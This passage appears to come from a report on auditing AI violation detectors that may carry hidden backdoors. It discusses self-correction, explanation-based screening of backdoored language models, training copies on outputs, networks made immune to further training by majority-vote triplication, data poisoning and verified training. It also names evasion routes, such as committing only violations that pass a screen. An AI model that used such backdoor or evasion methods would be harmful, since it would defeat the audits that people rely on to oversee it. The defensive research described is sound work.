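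This holds for every x, including the ones the builder most wants to corrupt, because the program receives only random numbers and cannot identify x from them. The guarantee requires only a low error rate on random inputs, which random tests measure. Once 300 tests without an error have bounded that rate at 1%, self-correction makes the answer to every input reliable.

Judging violations lacks this structure. Nobody knows how to add a random record to a forbidden job's record so that the user can work out the verdict on the original from the verdicts on the sum and the random record. The sum of two job records would usually be meaningless, and the detector's accuracy on real records is no evidence of how it treats meaningless ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some structure is necessary. If the correct answers follow no pattern, submitting inputs to a suspect program helps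 no more than collecting correctly labelled examples, so the user might as well train a new program.

They extend self-correction to three kinds of task in which the correct answers are close to a known mathematical form. The first is linear functions of ordinary real numbers. The original trick fails here because x − r may fall outside the range on which anyone has tested the program. Their method instead picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range, so the program probably answers correctly at both. The user extends the line through the two answers to x, repeats this several times and takes the median. The result is less precise than the program's typical answer, because in high dimensions the two points usually lie close together and far from x, which magnifies small errors. For inputs of 100 numbers,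 the program's typical answer has to be 2,000 times as precise as the answer the method guarantees.

For polynomials, which can include squares and products of the inputs, the method uses more points on the line and the errors grow much faster. With 100 numbers and polynomials of degree two, the proven bound allows an error to grow by a factor of about four billion. The paper also shows that, in a closely related setting, any such method must lose much of its precision.

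Yes-or-no rules over strings of bits are the closest case to violation detection. Any such rule equals a weighted sum of parities (whether a group of bits has an odd or even number of ones). The method works if every parity in the sum has a substantial weight. The user tests the suspect program on chosen inputs to find which parities matter, then discards its weights and estimates new ones from independently labelled examples. The new program is practically the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

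The requirements are strict. All strings of bits must be equally likely, which job records are not, and the suspect program must already be very accurate. If the correct rule depends on three bits, the program may err on at most about 0.04% of inputs, and the auditor would need about 6,900 tests without an error to establish that with 95% confidence. If the rule depends on ten bits, the limit is about 3 errors in 100 million inputs. An auditor who knows that a rule depends on only three yes-or-no facts could write the detector directly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a tax office's fraud detector to introduce the problem but leave open whether any broad class of real-world data has the structure their methods need.

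Hardware designers can apply the same principle to a memory chip that might contain a hidden trigger. A trusted circuit can scramble each 64-bit word with a secret random mask before storing it and remove the mask when the word comes back. If a backdoor in the chip responds to one particular word, an attacker can no longer deliver it. At a billion words a second, the chance that the word reaches the chip by accident within a year is about 0.2%. The chip might still respond to a pattern in the addresses or the timing, which the circuit would have to disguise separately. Scrambling works here because memory can store a word without interpreting it. An auditor cannot scramble the parts of a record that the rules concern, because a violation detector has to interpret them.

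### Flagging suspicious records as they arrive

The auditor can also leave the detector and the records unchanged, watch for records on which the detector behaves oddly, and send those to an independent examiner. Liu and Zou (2026) tried this in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* with language models that classify texts and briefly explain each answer. When a trigger determines the category, the explanation often has little to do with the text. Their score measures how many of the explanation's meaningful words appear in the text and how closely the explanation resembles the most similar clause in the text. The auditor needs 256 clean examples to learn which scores are normal, but needs no knowledge of the trigger.

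Liu and Zou planted four types of backdoor in two models of about 7 billion parameters each and used five collections of texts, including film reviews, news articles and toxic comments. Before screening, the triggers succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. They set the screening to reject 5% of clean texts, and it rejected at most 3.7%. After screening, fewer than 2% of the attacks succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, collection and backdoor. The highest success rate was 50%, in one model, for news articles with a trigger designed to blend into its context. In the other model, the success rate for the same collection and type of trigger was 1%.

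These backdoors changed only the category. Liu and Zou then trained one of the models to also give a convincing explanation that used words from the text. On news articles, with a threshold that rejected 10% of clean texts, 69% to 92% of the attacks succeeded. A more elaborate check requires the model to quote its evidence, then tests whether it gives the same answer for the quotations alone, the text without them and separate parts of the text. With this check, 46% to 63% of the attacks succeeded. Even when the threshold rejected 20% of clean texts, 43% to 51% succeeded.

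The second set of results is more relevant to a violation detector, because the detector's builder controls its explanations and may know how the auditor will check them. The study used fixed words and sentences as triggers, so it does not show how well the method would work against a signature. The detector would also have to give reasons for every record, which would cause the loss of confidentiality described earlier.

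Even a weak screen could help the auditor decide which records to examine. If it flagged 10% of the company's million records, an examiner could read all 100,000. A random sample of that size has a 65% chance of including at least one of ten exempted violations. If the screen had an independent 37% chance of catching each violation, as in the worst of the four results for the elaborate check, the chance of catching at least one would be 99%. But the company can run the same screen on its own copy of the detector and commit only violations that pass. The screen would then catch none of the ten, so some of the records the examiner reads should still be chosen at random.

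The auditor could also flag records by comparing the detector with a copy trained on its answers. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied the theory of this type of defence. In their model, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe it, an attacker alters a function on a small share of inputs. A defender who can read the altered program must work out what the original would have answered on one randomly chosen input.

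The defender's chances depend on how easy the function is to learn. If a moderate number of examples is enough to learn it, the defender can collect the altered program's answers to random inputs, train a fresh copy on them and flag any input where their answers differ. The examples almost never include an altered input, so the copy learns the original function. But some functions are too complex to learn this way, and Christiano and colleagues show that obfuscation can then defeat even a defender who has the full code. The model also requires the final input to be random, whereas the company chooses its own violations.

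An auditor can avoid a signature-based exemption by training a copy of the detector only on the detector's outputs for the auditor's own records. The theorem that explains why tests miss the exemption also implies that these outputs match a clean detector's, so the copy cannot learn the exemption from them. The auditor must not train the copy on the company's live records, which may include exempted violations.

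The copy also has drawbacks. It may need far more than the 3,000 answers available in the worked case. It will inherit many of the detector's ordinary blind spots, and it may learn a behavioural exemption if the pattern appears in the training examples. The company may also refuse, because a good copy would reveal much of what it wants to keep secret.

### Further training

An auditor who receives the detector's weights can continue training it on trusted examples, but this may not remove a backdoor. The sleeper agents described earlier kept their backdoors through several kinds of further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a network can even be immune to the usual training method.

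That method, gradient descent, estimates how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The proof uses a new network built from three identical copies of the original and a unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any one weight in the copies can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the voting unit do not alter the result either. Every estimate is therefore zero, so gradient descent changes none of the weights, whatever examples the auditor uses. The new network gives the same answers as the original and is about three times as large.

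A signature check usually survives training even without the extra copies. It returns "no valid signature" for every record the auditor can produce, so the training examples provide no signal for gradient descent to change it.

A network that does not change at all during training should make an auditor suspicious, and someone who reads the weights could notice the three copies. The auditor could also replace whole layers with random weights and retrain them. This may destroy a backdoor, but the more of the network the auditor replaces, the closer this comes to training a new detector. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors that are undetectable in the weights can also survive further training.

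### Controlling how the detector is made

It may be easier to keep a backdoor out than to remove it later. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verified training, in which the builder gives the auditor a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training program correctly. The auditor can check the proof with much less work than the training took, and would almost certainly catch a builder who cheated. If the agreed program contains no signature check, the builder cannot quietly add one afterwards.

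The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. A builder could plant the backdoor for random Fourier features by tampering only with these numbers, and still prove that the program ran correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the auditor can supply the random numbers, the builder can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together.

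In a simple version of the third remedy, each server picks a random string and publishes a hash of it before any server reveals its string. Once the strings are revealed, the servers combine them bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1. If at least one server chose honestly, no other server could have picked its own string to control the result. A dishonest server might still refuse to reveal its string after seeing the others, so the parties need to agree beforehand on what happens then.

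Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself. An auditor with enough computing power could instead repeat the training with the same data and random numbers and compare the weights, if the hardware gives identical results each time.

Neither method shows that the training data are clean. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If 250 of ten million training documents are malicious, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 7% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 119,000, and someone reading it would still have to recognise the malicious document.

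Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters for poisoned data, records of where the data came from, strict access controls and tamper-proof logs, though they consider all of these defences significantly underdeveloped. These measures mostly help a developer who wants to keep out intruders and disloyal employees. If the developer itself is under suspicion, the auditor has to control the logs and choose or check the data.

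Verified training still narrows the builder's options. A company that can only poison the data would probably have to use a fixed phrase or pattern as the trigger, which an auditor could copy from a single captured record.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit when the auditor who hires the builder lacks expertise as well as computing power. The proof shows that the builder followed a particular training procedure, but such an auditor may be unable to judge that procedure. The builder could then write the backdoor into the training program and truthfully prove that it ran that program.

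A more direct solution is to have someone other than the inspected company build the detector. The company could then get a key only from the builder, but the builder might sell it one, much as Snoogle could sell its profile-cleaning service to loan applicants.

An outside builder may also need the company's records as training data, which gives the company a chance to poison that data. The auditor can rely less on any one builder by commissioning detectors from several and investigating any record that at least one detector flags. This helps only if the detectors do not share a flaw, for example because they were trained on the same poisoned data or built on the same underlying model.
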